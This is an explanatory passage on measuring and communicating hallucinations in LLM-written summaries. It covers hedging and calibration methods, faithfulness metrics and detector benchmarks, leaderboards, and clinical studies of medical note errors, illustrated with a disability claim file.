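Here logit(μ) is the logarithm of the odds, σ turns the result back into a probability, and the method learns w and b from the marked answers. If w is 0.5 and b is 0, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The system then picks hedges from a list that readers would take to mean about 75%, and a model rewrites the answer with them. The list was built from ratings by language models, not people. Across five models and three sets of questions, the method improved calibration by up to 58%.

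### Less specific claims

Instead of hedging, a system can also make a claim vaguer until it is confident that the claim is true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) gives the example of a model unsure which US city is the largest. Instead of "possibly Los Angeles", it can answer "a coastal city", which is also true of New York. The method samples many answers, groups them by meaning and writes a claim broad enough to cover several groups. A conformal procedure then sets how broad the claims must be to reach a given accuracy. On one difficult set of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model gave more accurate answers than GPT-4o by being less specific.

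For the claim file, this method might change "She fell on March 13" to "She fell in March". Both documents support the new sentence, and the exact day may not matter. But the new sentence hides the conflict between the two dates. "Her doctor limited how much she may lift" is equally safe but leaves out the figure the decision may depend on.

### How consistently models use hedges

Words that express confidence are useful only if they keep the same meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets, most of them sets of questions. They measured whether each model used a word such as "perhaps" at a similar level of internal confidence every time, even if people use the word differently.

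When a model used a phrase such as "likely", its confidence differed from its usual level for that phrase by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points within one dataset and 12 to 29 points between datasets. For GPT-5, the difference was 11 points within a dataset and 26 between datasets. The models also used different phrases at similar levels of confidence, so "possible" and "likely" did not reliably indicate different levels.

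Most models appeared to rank the phrases consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the distinction between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without hedges, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader could therefore learn more from whether such a model hedged than from which hedge it used.

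Models also have trouble putting uncertainty into words when they receive the numbers directly. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about topics such as floods and cancer, and had them describe each one by choosing phrases such as "likely" and "very likely" from fixed lists. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but the order of the phrases did not reliably match the order of the numbers. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was than when describing how likely the event was. Supplying the exact figures instead of raw samples did not solve the problem.

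The safer design uses ordinary software and a fixed table to convert numerical confidence estimates into words, much as Eikema and colleagues did for their training data. Developers can then check the table against human judgments for each kind of document and correct it without retraining the model.

### Ways to show doubt to the reader

A well-calibrated estimate can still confuse the reader if it appears in the wrong place. These are five ways to show the doubt about the lifting limit:

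| Method | What the examiner sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge in the text | "Her doctor probably told her not to lift more than 10 pounds." | Seems to question whether the doctor set a limit |
| Flag on the claim | "Not more than 10 pounds [check scan, page 61: may be 40]" | Interrupts the text |
| List of unresolved points | "Lifting limit: 10 or 40 pounds (page 61)" | The examiner may not read the list |
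| Less specific claim | "Her doctor limited how much she may lift." | Leaves out the figure |
| Abstention | "The lifting limit is not legible (page 61)." | Withholds a reading that is probably right |

Hedges in the text of a summary read naturally, but readers can't tell whether they express the source's doubt or the system's. It is clearer to reserve hedges in the text for the source's doubts and to show the system's doubts in a different form.

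Flags suit doubts about a single reading, because the examiner sees them where she needs them. Each flag should include the reason for the doubt and the alternative reading, since an examiner who sees only "70% confident" won't know what to look for. A list is better for problems that involve several pages, such as the two dates of the fall, or that have no sentence to flag, such as the missing Appendix C. A serious doubt can appear in both places, so that an examiner who skips the list still sees the flag.

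Flagging every claim would not show the examiner which ones most need checking. Suppose a summary has 30 claims, and well-calibrated scores give 25 of them a 98% chance of being supported and five a 70% chance. The expected number of unsupported claims is 25 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.30 = 2. The five doubtful claims account for three-quarters of that total, so flagging only those lets the examiner find most of the errors with five checks. If all 30 were flagged, she would need six times as many checks to find the rest, and she would probably start to ignore the flags. Blanket hedging such as "the file may suggest" has the same effect and also weakens findings that the source states firmly.

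The threshold for a flag should also depend on how much harm the error could do. Confidence of 95% may be enough for the name of the claimant's employer but not for a lifting limit that could decide the claim.

Abstaining makes sense when no reading is much more likely than the others, or when the input can't support the statement. A flag is better for the smudged limit because it gives the examiner both the probable figure and the alternative. The system should abstain on the lifting tests because their results are missing. Refusing to summarize the file at all is reasonable only when the gaps affect most of it, for example if the scanner produced readable text for 40 of the 300 pages.

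## Automatic scoring of faithfulness

An examiner can check one summary of the claim file by hand, but a developer who wants to know whether a new model makes fewer errors has to check hundreds of summaries, and usually uses a program to do it. These programs also make errors, so a published hallucination rate depends on both the model that wrote the summaries and the program that scored them.

### Word overlap

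The oldest measures compare a summary with a reference summary, which is one that a person wrote of the same document. ROUGE, the best known, counts the words or word sequences that the two share. Suppose the reference for page 88 is "A radiologist reported a possible vertebral fracture." Scored on single words, two other sentences compare with it as follows:

| Sentence | Words shared with the reference | Score |
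|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reported a vertebral fracture. | 6 of 6 | 92% |
| The scan may show a broken bone in her spine. | 1 of 10 | 12% |

The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the sentence's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the sentence. The sentence that drops the radiologist's doubt scores far higher than the one that keeps it, because "possible" is only one word in seven. This helps explain why Maynez and colleagues found almost no relation between word overlap and faithfulness. The method also requires someone to summarize all 300 pages first, and it penalizes summaries for including accurate details that this person left out.

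### Comparing the summary with the source

Newer measures compare the summary directly with the document.

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely the first is to entail the second. SummaC applies such a model to pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the results. Later models were trained on more varied examples. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. AlignScore has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, while MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples written by a larger model. These models take little compute to run, but many can process only short texts.

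Question-answering measures turn the summary into questions, answer each question once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. This method can miss a hedge that the summary dropped. Suppose "She may have fractured a vertebra" in the source becomes "She fractured a vertebra" in the summary. A program might write the question "What did she fracture?" The answer from both texts would be "a vertebra", because the question already assumes the fracture.

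Other measures split the summary into claims and search for evidence, as the checking loops do, then report the share of claims that the evidence supports. A summary with 14 supported claims out of 15 scores 93%. Splitting can expose one false detail in a mostly accurate sentence, but if the search misses the right page, a correct claim counts as unsupported.

A model judge receives the source, the summary and an instruction, and returns a verdict or a rating. It may be able to read a long document whole, and developers can add rules about hedges or time limits without retraining it. It can also explain its verdict. However, it costs more to run than a smaller detector. In tests by Si and colleagues, 1,200 checks cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and $0.10 with an 8-billion-parameter detector.

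### Scoring a long document

Because many metrics cannot read a whole file, researchers often use them on selected passages. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a method from an earlier measure, LongDocFACTScore. A program converts every sentence of the source and the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each summary sentence, it finds the K source sentences with the most similar numbers and adds up to w neighboring sentences on each side, which gives K passages. A metric M scores the summary sentence s against each passage p, and the highest score counts:

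score(s) = max [M(s, p₁), M(s, p₂), …, M(s, p_K)]

The score of a summary with m sentences is the average:

summary score = [score(s₁) + score(s₂) + … + score(sₘ)] / m

The neighboring sentences can supply a detail that the matching sentence lacks, such as the six weeks for which the lifting limit applies.

Taking the maximum works when one passage contains all the evidence. It fails when a statement depends on two distant passages, as the statement about the conflicting dates does. With invented but plausible scores, the result might look like this:

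| Summary sentence | Score against page 4 | Score against page 61 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fell on March 13. | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The employer and the doctor date the fall ten days apart. | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two pages entail the second sentence only when combined, and the formula never combines them. Raising K adds more passages but still treats each one separately, and raising w cannot close a gap of 57 pages. The formula therefore gives a higher score to the sentence that omits the conflict than to the one that reports it. A metric that checks a sentence against both pages at once would not penalize the sentence that reports the conflict. To avoid rewarding the one that omits it, the metric must also look for evidence against a statement that one page clearly supports.

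Averaging has a drawback of its own. If 19 sentences score 0.95 and an invented one scores 0.05, the summary still gets 0.91.

### Edits that should not change the score

Mujahid and colleagues tested whether six metrics would give the same score to summaries with the same meaning. They had GPT-4o edit summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers in seven ways. It paraphrased them, simplified their sentences, replaced words with synonyms, reduced the variety of words, compressed them further, inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, and reworded statements as equivalent negations. For example, "She cannot sit for more than twenty minutes" could become "It is not true that she can sit for more than twenty minutes."

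| Metric | How it works | Main weakness in the test |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability that a language model gives to the summary after reading the source | Scores fell after nearly every edit to the legal summaries |
| SummaC (two versions) | Entailment between pairs of sentences | Moderate changes after compression and negation |
| AlignScore | Model trained on entailment, questions and summaries | Large drops in the legal summaries after paraphrasing, compression and negation |
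| UniEval | Model that answers questions about the summary's quality | Failed on negation in all three datasets |
| MiniCheck | Model trained to classify sentences as supported or not | Small changes overall, but trouble with negation, especially in the legal summaries |

Mujahid and colleagues consider UniEval and MiniCheck relatively robust, but the weakness with negation is a serious problem for medical text. In the clinical documents that Du and colleagues studied, 35% of the findings were negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia".

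The scores also depended on how much text surrounded each retrieved sentence. With two neighbors on each side instead of none, AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Scores from the two versions of SummaC barely changed. Developers also can't compare scores across metrics. With no neighbors, the science fiction summaries, which experts had written, averaged 0.67 on UniEval and 0.11 on MiniCheck. Developers would need to check a cutoff of 0.5 against human judgments for each metric before using it.

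Broad statements were harder to score than specific ones. Mujahid and colleagues call a claim information-dense if it resembles many sentences of the source, as "Her injury limits what she can do" would in the claim file. In the legal and fiction datasets, such claims tended to get lower scores. They think this is because the evidence is spread over many passages. In the computer science dataset, which combined several papers per summary, such claims tended to get higher scores on many metrics, possibly because several papers repeat the same claim. Scores for a disability file with many repeated reports could follow this pattern more closely than the one for court judgments.

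No people judged the long summaries in this study. A drop in score after an edit by GPT-4o is strong evidence of a fault in the metric only if the edit preserved the meaning, which the researchers checked with an entailment model. The result for dense claims is even weaker evidence, because the low scores for some broad statements may have been correct.

### How often detectors are right

To measure accuracy, researchers need summaries that people have labeled. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from 75 short passages, each with summaries by ten models, and favored passages on whose summaries five popular detectors disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors. Here are some of the results, with 50% equal to guessing:

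| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o, which splits the summary | 62.3% |
| o1-mini with a simple prompt | 61.2% |
| TruLens, which also splits the summary | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 56.2% |
| Vectara's HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt | 52.2% |
| AlignScore (large version) | 52.0% |

For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70% of errors were summaries accepted despite a clear, harmful hallucination. MiniCheck flagged summaries more readily and raised more false alarms.

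Training a model to reason appears to make it a better judge, but asking for reasoning in the prompt may not. The FACTS prompt, from a Google DeepMind benchmark, tells the judge to reason step by step. It did worse than the simple prompt with all four OpenAI models that Bao and colleagues tried. They suggest that a judge can hallucinate while reasoning and reach the wrong verdict as a result. Yet o1-mini and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, did better than GPT-4o with either prompt. In Si and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.4 with its reasoning mode on and 76.8 with it off.

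Si and colleagues report much higher scores. Their detector, FaithLens, learned from explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written. The researchers discarded examples with a wrong verdict or an unhelpful explanation, then rewarded the detector for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the right answer. They tested it on 12 datasets of claims and source texts, including news summaries, meeting summaries and answers based on retrieved passages. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims:

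| Detector | Average of 12 datasets | Meeting summaries | Claims needing several steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 81.1 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.9 | 73.6 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 76.5 | 73.3 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are nearly tied on average, but FaithLens did better on meetings, the material most similar to the claimant's interview. MiniCheck scored almost six points lower on claims that need several steps, which is consistent with the difficulty of checking claims when the evidence is in separate places.

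The choice of test cases mattered more than the choice of detector. By the same measure, GPT-4o scored 39.9 on FaithBench with a simple prompt and 76.1 here, a gap of 36 points. The best and worst detectors in the table above are only 11 points apart. FaithBench contains mostly hard cases, so its scores probably understate how well detectors do on ordinary summaries. But an agency most needs a detector for the hard cases.

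Splitting claims made little difference in Si and colleagues' tests, changing GPT-4o's average from 76.1 to 76.6 and GPT-5.2's from 86.1 to 85.9. In FaithBench, however, the two methods that split summaries were among the best. Both results make sense if splitting mainly helps with whole summaries, since the detectors in Si and colleagues' study usually received a single claim.

Average accuracy can also obscure whether a detector mostly misses hallucinations or mostly raises false alarms. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page of benchmark results, lists a Vectara detector (version not named) with 100% precision and 26.9% recall. Every answer it flagged contained a hallucination, but it missed almost three-quarters of the answers that had one. RT4CHART, a newer method, found 71.8% of the answers with hallucinations, with 84.5% precision.

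*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, which gives the judge examples of errors that people have already marked. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from retrieved passages.) When the judge grades a new summary, the examples are marked summaries of the same passage by other models. This should help because models often get the same detail wrong. Tamber and colleagues report that the examples substantially improve automatic evaluation.

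FaithJudge suits a fixed benchmark, where annotators mark some summaries once and the judge can then grade any number of new models. It is of little use for a new claim file, which has no marked summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for models current in 2025, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.1%.

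### Errors in the human labels

All these accuracy figures are measured against human labels, but annotators miss errors too. In FaithBench, agreement between annotators working alone was sometimes as low as 0, which is no better than chance. It reached 0.75 for the clear categories only after they discussed their disagreements. Si and colleagues used corrected versions of their datasets because an earlier review found 6.6% of the original examples mislabeled and another 9.1% ambiguous.

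Annotators may also be more lenient than the definition, under which one unsupported sentence in ten makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people follow the strict rule. Most benchmarks have only one human label per summary, so the researchers had five open models judge every sentence and combined the results in two ways. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is unsupported. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with nine supported sentences out of ten scores 0.9.

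On two of the four benchmarks, the human labels correlated more closely with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. The largest gap was for the judge OLMo 3 7B on DiverSumm, the benchmark with the longest summaries, where the correlation was 0.29 for the mean and 0.15 for the minimum.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern. One false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean, so an error-prone judge would make the mean look better even if the human labels were strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes this explanation would require and had 492 sentences labeled by hand for comparison. The judges disagreed with these labels on 10% to 29% of the sentences, in every case less than the explanation would require.

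In the four benchmarks, all five judges objected to at least one sentence in 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. A reviewer examined 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The errors included invented content, wrong names and overstatement. Some were stray text from web pages, which an annotator might reasonably have ignored.

The manual review was small, and the correlations were weak for both rules (at most 0.47), so "people average" is only a rough description of what the annotators did. Even so, the confirmed errors show that some labels are wrong in a predictable direction. If an annotator accepted a summary with one false sentence, a strict detector loses points for correctly rejecting it, so agreement with human labels can favor a lenient detector. For the claim file, it would be better to have people label each claim separately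 and have software apply the strict rule.

### Scoring omissions and certainty

None of these methods detects omissions. A key-fact checklist can, because it starts from the reader's needs. Someone who knows the purpose of the summary lists the facts it must include, preferably before seeing any summaries. A person or a model judge then looks for each fact. The list can also specify how certain or limited the fact should be, which allows separate scores for coverage and certainty. Here is a checklist applied to the bad summary of the claim file:

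| Key fact | Mentioned | Right certainty and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Fell from a loading dock | Yes | Yes |
| Fall dated March 3 and March 13 | Yes, one date | No |
| Possible vertebral fracture | Yes | No |
| MRI advised | No | No |
| Doctor's lifting limit, until a review in six weeks | Yes | No |
| Says she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes | Yes | No |
| Worked for two weeks in April | No | No |
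| Lifting test results missing | No | No |

The summary mentions five of the eight facts (63%) but gets only one completely right (13%). The careful summary gets all eight right, but that score depends on the list writer's choice of facts. The careful summary does not mention that pain ended the claimant's return to work, and adding this as a ninth fact would lower its score to 89%. A checklist also doesn't penalize invented statements, so developers need a faithfulness measure as well.

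A model judge can also answer a fixed set of questions. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, a model writes questions about aspects of faithfulness such as accuracy, consistency and attribution. The judge then rates each summary or answer from 1 to 10 on every question. Software averages the ratings for each aspect, and a small program trained on English examples with human labels turns the averages into a verdict.

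With a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters as the judge, this method had an average balanced accuracy of 74.9% on news summaries in eight other languages, compared with 70.1% for a single direct question and 72.0% for the best existing checklist method. On answers based on retrieved passages, the figures were 81.6%, 76.7% and 78.1% respectively. Having several copies of the judge debate the case gave the worst results, 64.4% on the summaries and 67.0% on the answers. In Burmese, the direct question did better than this method.

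Separate ratings also show what went wrong. Six of the questions concern certainty, and low ratings on them would lead a developer to look for lost hedges, which a single verdict of "unfaithful" would not do. But the final verdict can still mislead if the program was trained on lenient human labels. Ratings for certainty are also less exact than the measures that compare each hedge with its counterpart in the source. In medicine, clinicians have tested whether model judges agree with them.

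### The Vectara and FACTS leaderboards

Vectara has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023. Its first leaderboard used about 1,000 articles, and the best models eventually scored nearly the same. The new leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them simple and half complex. A simple article might be a news story about panic attacks, and a complex one might be part of a processor's technical manual.

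Vectara's commercial detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate, which refusals lower. Its charts of the best models include only models that answered at least 95% of the time. Vectara also reports the average length of the summaries.

The first results on the new articles date from late 2025. Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro, which was much stronger at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6% and was not in the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for long and complex articles.

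These figures are not a ranking of 2026 models, and later reports of the leaderboard are hard to compare with them. Lenz, a fact-checking website, quotes a March 2026 blog with rates of about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8% to 12% for GPT-5.2. The blog describes a test on short documents, which fits the old leaderboard better than the new one. Anyone quoting a Vectara rate should therefore give its date and the set of articles used.

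Vectara sells both HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the leaderboard ends by offering them to readers. High hallucination rates make these products look more necessary. This commercial interest gives Vectara no obvious reason to favor one developer's model over another's, and its researchers published HHEM's poor result on FaithBench themselves. But the articles are private, so outsiders cannot check the detector's results on them. The privacy does prevent developers from training models on the articles.

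Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding also covers long documents. It gives models a document and a request, and several model judges decide whether the response is based entirely on the document. According to figures that Lenz quotes from the company Galileo, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led an early ranking with 83.6%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash with 82.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 80.0%. The leader's margin of error was 1.8 points, so its lead over second place could be chance. All three models are from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Google has an interest in the results because it runs the benchmark and develops some of the models in it.

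### What a flagged rate means

Both leaderboards count whole summaries or responses, so the result depends on length. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, and errors occur independently. The chance that a summary of 15 claims contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

If 1% of claims are wrong, a response with 30 claims has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. Confusing the error rate per claim with the error rate per response therefore leads to large mistakes. The text that Lenz quotes, for example, interprets the FACTS scores as meaning that a fifth to a quarter of factual claims fail. But a score of 83.6% means that 16.4% of responses fail. If each response had 15 claims, about 1.2% of claims would be wrong. These calculations are approximate because they assume that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads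 a page may get several claims wrong.

The detector's mistakes also change the result. Sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that it flags, and specificity is the share of good summaries that it accepts. If p is the true share of bad summaries, then:

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 10% of summaries. The share of summaries that are unfaithful, p, then satisfies 0.10 = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 6.7%. Out of 1,000 summaries, the detector flags 100, of which 47 are false alarms, and misses 13 of the 67 unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 87.5%, far above any result on FaithBench.

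With the same detector, a flagged rate of 20% would mean a true rate of 20%. A model that is flagged twice as often as another (20% versus 10%) may therefore hallucinate three times as often. When the flagged rate is low, the detector's errors can account for most of it. A detector with 95% specificity would flag 5% of summaries even if they were all faithful. HHEM must have raised fewer false alarms than that on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, because it flagged only 3.3% of them. With 98% specificity and 80% sensitivity, that 3.3% would mean a true rate of 1.7%. With no false alarms and the 26.9% recall that Wizwand lists, it would mean 12%.

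Scoring more articles reduces the effect of chance but does not correct the detector's errors. With about 7,700 articles, chance alone would move a 10% rate by only about 0.7 points in either direction.

Three invented models show how length and detector error combine, using the same 80% and 95%:

| Model | Claims per summary | Errors per claim | Summaries with an error | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
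| A | 15 | 1.0% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| B | 30 | 0.5% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| C | 8 | 1.5% | 11.4% | 13.5% |

C would rank first even though its claims are wrong most often. B would tie with A even though it makes half as many errors per claim and reports twice as much. The comparison may be even less fair to B in practice, because a detector that checks each claim has more chances to wrongly flag a long summary. If it wrongly rejects 0.5% of faithful claims, it will flag 7% of faithful summaries with 15 claims and 14% of those with 30.

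A detector may also be better at finding one model's errors than another's. If two models each produce unfaithful summaries 10% of the time, and the detector catches 80% of one model's and 60% of the other's while wrongly flagging 5% of the faithful summaries from both, it will flag 12.5% of the first model's summaries and 10.5% of the second's. A two-point gap on a leaderboard could therefore appear between equally faithful models.

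An agency choosing a model for claim files can reduce these problems by giving every model the same length limit and counting errors per claim as well as per summary. It should then have people check a random sample of each model's flagged and unflagged summaries. In the example of 1,000 summaries, a sample of 50 flagged summaries would be enough to show that about half are false alarms. Only 13 of the 900 unflagged summaries would contain an error, so reviewers would have to read several hundred to estimate how many errors the detector misses.

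## How medical summaries are evaluated

A hallucination rate counts a summary with the wrong clinic name the same as one with an invented stroke. Medical researchers therefore often have clinicians read the summaries, count omissions as well as hallucinations, and mark the errors that could affect the patient's care. Few studies estimate the possible harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analyzed the risk to patients and only two tested a system on data from other institutions or patient groups.

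### Grading errors sentence by sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reports a study in which 50 doctors checked 450 notes of medical consultations, nearly all of them written by GPT-4. The notes came from 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly of mock consultations in primary care. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a London company, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product.

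The evaluation had five steps:

1. Two doctors read each sentence of the note and mark it as a hallucination if the transcript does not support it.
2. They read each sentence of the transcript and mark it as an omission if it is clinically relevant but missing from the note.
3. They call an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or care when nobody corrects it, and "minor" otherwise.
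4. A senior clinician settles disagreements.
5. The researchers estimate how likely the major errors are and how much harm they could do.

They sorted hallucinations into four classes, shown here with invented examples from the claim file:

| Class | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: information that is not in the source | 82 | "Tests confirmed her limits" |
| Negation: denial of a relevant fact | 56 | "She has not worked since the fall" |
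| Contextual: a mixture of unrelated topics | 33 | "She cannot lift more than 20 pounds", with the number taken from the twenty minutes she can sit |
| Causality: a cause that nobody stated | 20 | "She takes gabapentin because of her fall" |

No error class covers a dropped hedge, although Du and colleagues found that models often state possible diagnoses as definite. If a summary contains "She fractured a vertebra" without the original hedge, a doctor might count the sentence as a fabrication or might accept it because the transcript mentions a fracture.

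Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of these were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were omissions, and 286 of these were major. Asgari and colleagues consider hallucinations more likely to cause harm because 44% of them were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, because omissions were much more common overall.

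The 1.47% is an average over 18 setups, including one in which clinicians wrote the notes, so it is not the error rate of any one system. The doctors who checked the notes received £5 per note, for which they had to read about 29 sentences of note and 110 of transcript. Payment per note gave them a reason to hurry, and any errors they missed would make the reported rates too low.

### Likelihood and harm

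For the last step, Asgari and colleagues adapted a method from the safety assessment of medical devices. They rated the likelihood of each error from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). They rated its consequence from "minor" (such as a brief upset for one patient) through "major" (such as the death of one patient) to "catastrophic" (such as the deaths of several). They then used a grid to combine the two ratings into a level of risk, so a rare error that could kill a patient may rank above a common one with minor consequences.

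The likelihood in this grid is how often the error appears in a note. For the error to harm a patient, a clinician must also believe and act on it, and that probability is much harder to estimate. Each experiment also had only 25 notes, so a single error meant a rate of 4%, and even an experiment with no errors could not show that the true rate was below 1%.

### What changing the prompt achieved

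The researchers used the error counts to revise their prompts. These are the results of four experiments, each with 25 notes:

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 5: list of facts first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 8: structured prompt with detailed rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 11: fixed form with detailed rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

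The prompt in Experiment 3 included the warning "Every decision you take is life or death". Experiment 8 dropped this warning and added specific rules, such as to include important negative findings, preserve quantities and give the dose of each medicine. It also had the model label each problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown, so the note could record a doubt such as "possible fracture". Since Experiment 8 changed several things at once, its result doesn't show which change helped most.

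In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This produced about six times as many major hallucinations as Experiment 3. The result does not necessarily contradict the advice to collect quotations before writing, because a short fact in the model's own words can lose context that an exact quotation keeps. One experiment with a 2023 model is also not enough to rule out the method.

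Asgari and colleagues mostly revised and tested their prompts on the same consultations, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. They also compared their best results with an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Experiment 8 had 0.4 major omissions per note, but 3.4 when minor ones are included, which is much closer to the earlier study's four. The researchers' own clinicians wrote notes with slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

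### Emergency department summaries

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department, none of which led to a hospital admission. The median note had about 800 words, and GPT-4's median summary had 235.

Two resident doctors checked ten parts of each summary, such as the patient's history, examination and plan. They counted a statement as an inaccuracy if the note gave the correct information, and as a hallucination if the statement was new and the note had no correct version of it. Both are hallucinations under the definition used here.

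| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors of any kind | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one relevant omission | 47% | 50% |

Both models date from 2023, so these rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are still instructive. Of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, 15 filled in words that someone had removed from the notes to protect the patients' privacy. Notes in ordinary use do not have these gaps, so the study probably overstates the hallucination rate for them. However, a model could fill in a smudged word on a scanned page in the same way. Another 11 hallucinations were follow-up appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged, and seven were advice on when to return to the emergency department. With such advice, the summary records a warning that the patient may never have received,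 even though the advice looks harmless.

A senior emergency physician scored the possible harm of each GPT-4 error on an adapted version of a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality:

| Score | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
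| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

The mean score was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, which scored 6, GPT-4 filled a removed passage with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The other two scored 4. One summary omitted that staff had activated the stroke emergency response, and another omitted a patient's measured eye pressure.

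A low mean can hide serious errors. For example, 57 inconveniences and 43 harmless slips would give a mean of 0.57, while eight potentially fatal errors and 92 harmless slips would give 0.56. Reporting the number of errors at each level is therefore more useful. The scores came from one physician, and another might have scored the same errors differently.

### Rates per sentence and per summary

Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% and Williams and colleagues' 42% seem to describe very different levels of quality. But the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of summaries. Counting errors per document brings them much closer:

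| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 1.47% of sentences | 42% of summaries |
| Documents | 450 | 100 |
| Unsupported or contradicted statements | 191 | 58 (48 hallucinations and 10 inaccuracies) |
| Average per document | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The average note in Asgari and colleagues' study had 29 sentences. If errors were independent, the share of notes with at least one hallucination would be:

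1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

The actual share is not much higher and may be lower. Experiment 5 accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations, all in the same 25 notes. Even if the other 137 were each in a different note, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) would contain one.

The omission rate uses a different denominator, the number of sentences in the transcript. Transcripts can include greetings and small talk, which lower the omission rate without improving the note. By the published percentages, omissions (3.45%) were about twice as common as hallucinations (1.47%), but per note they were about nine times as common (3.8 compared with 0.42).

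*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in what researchers count could explain part of that range. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported the numbers of documents, statements and errors, because readers could then calculate errors per document or per statement.

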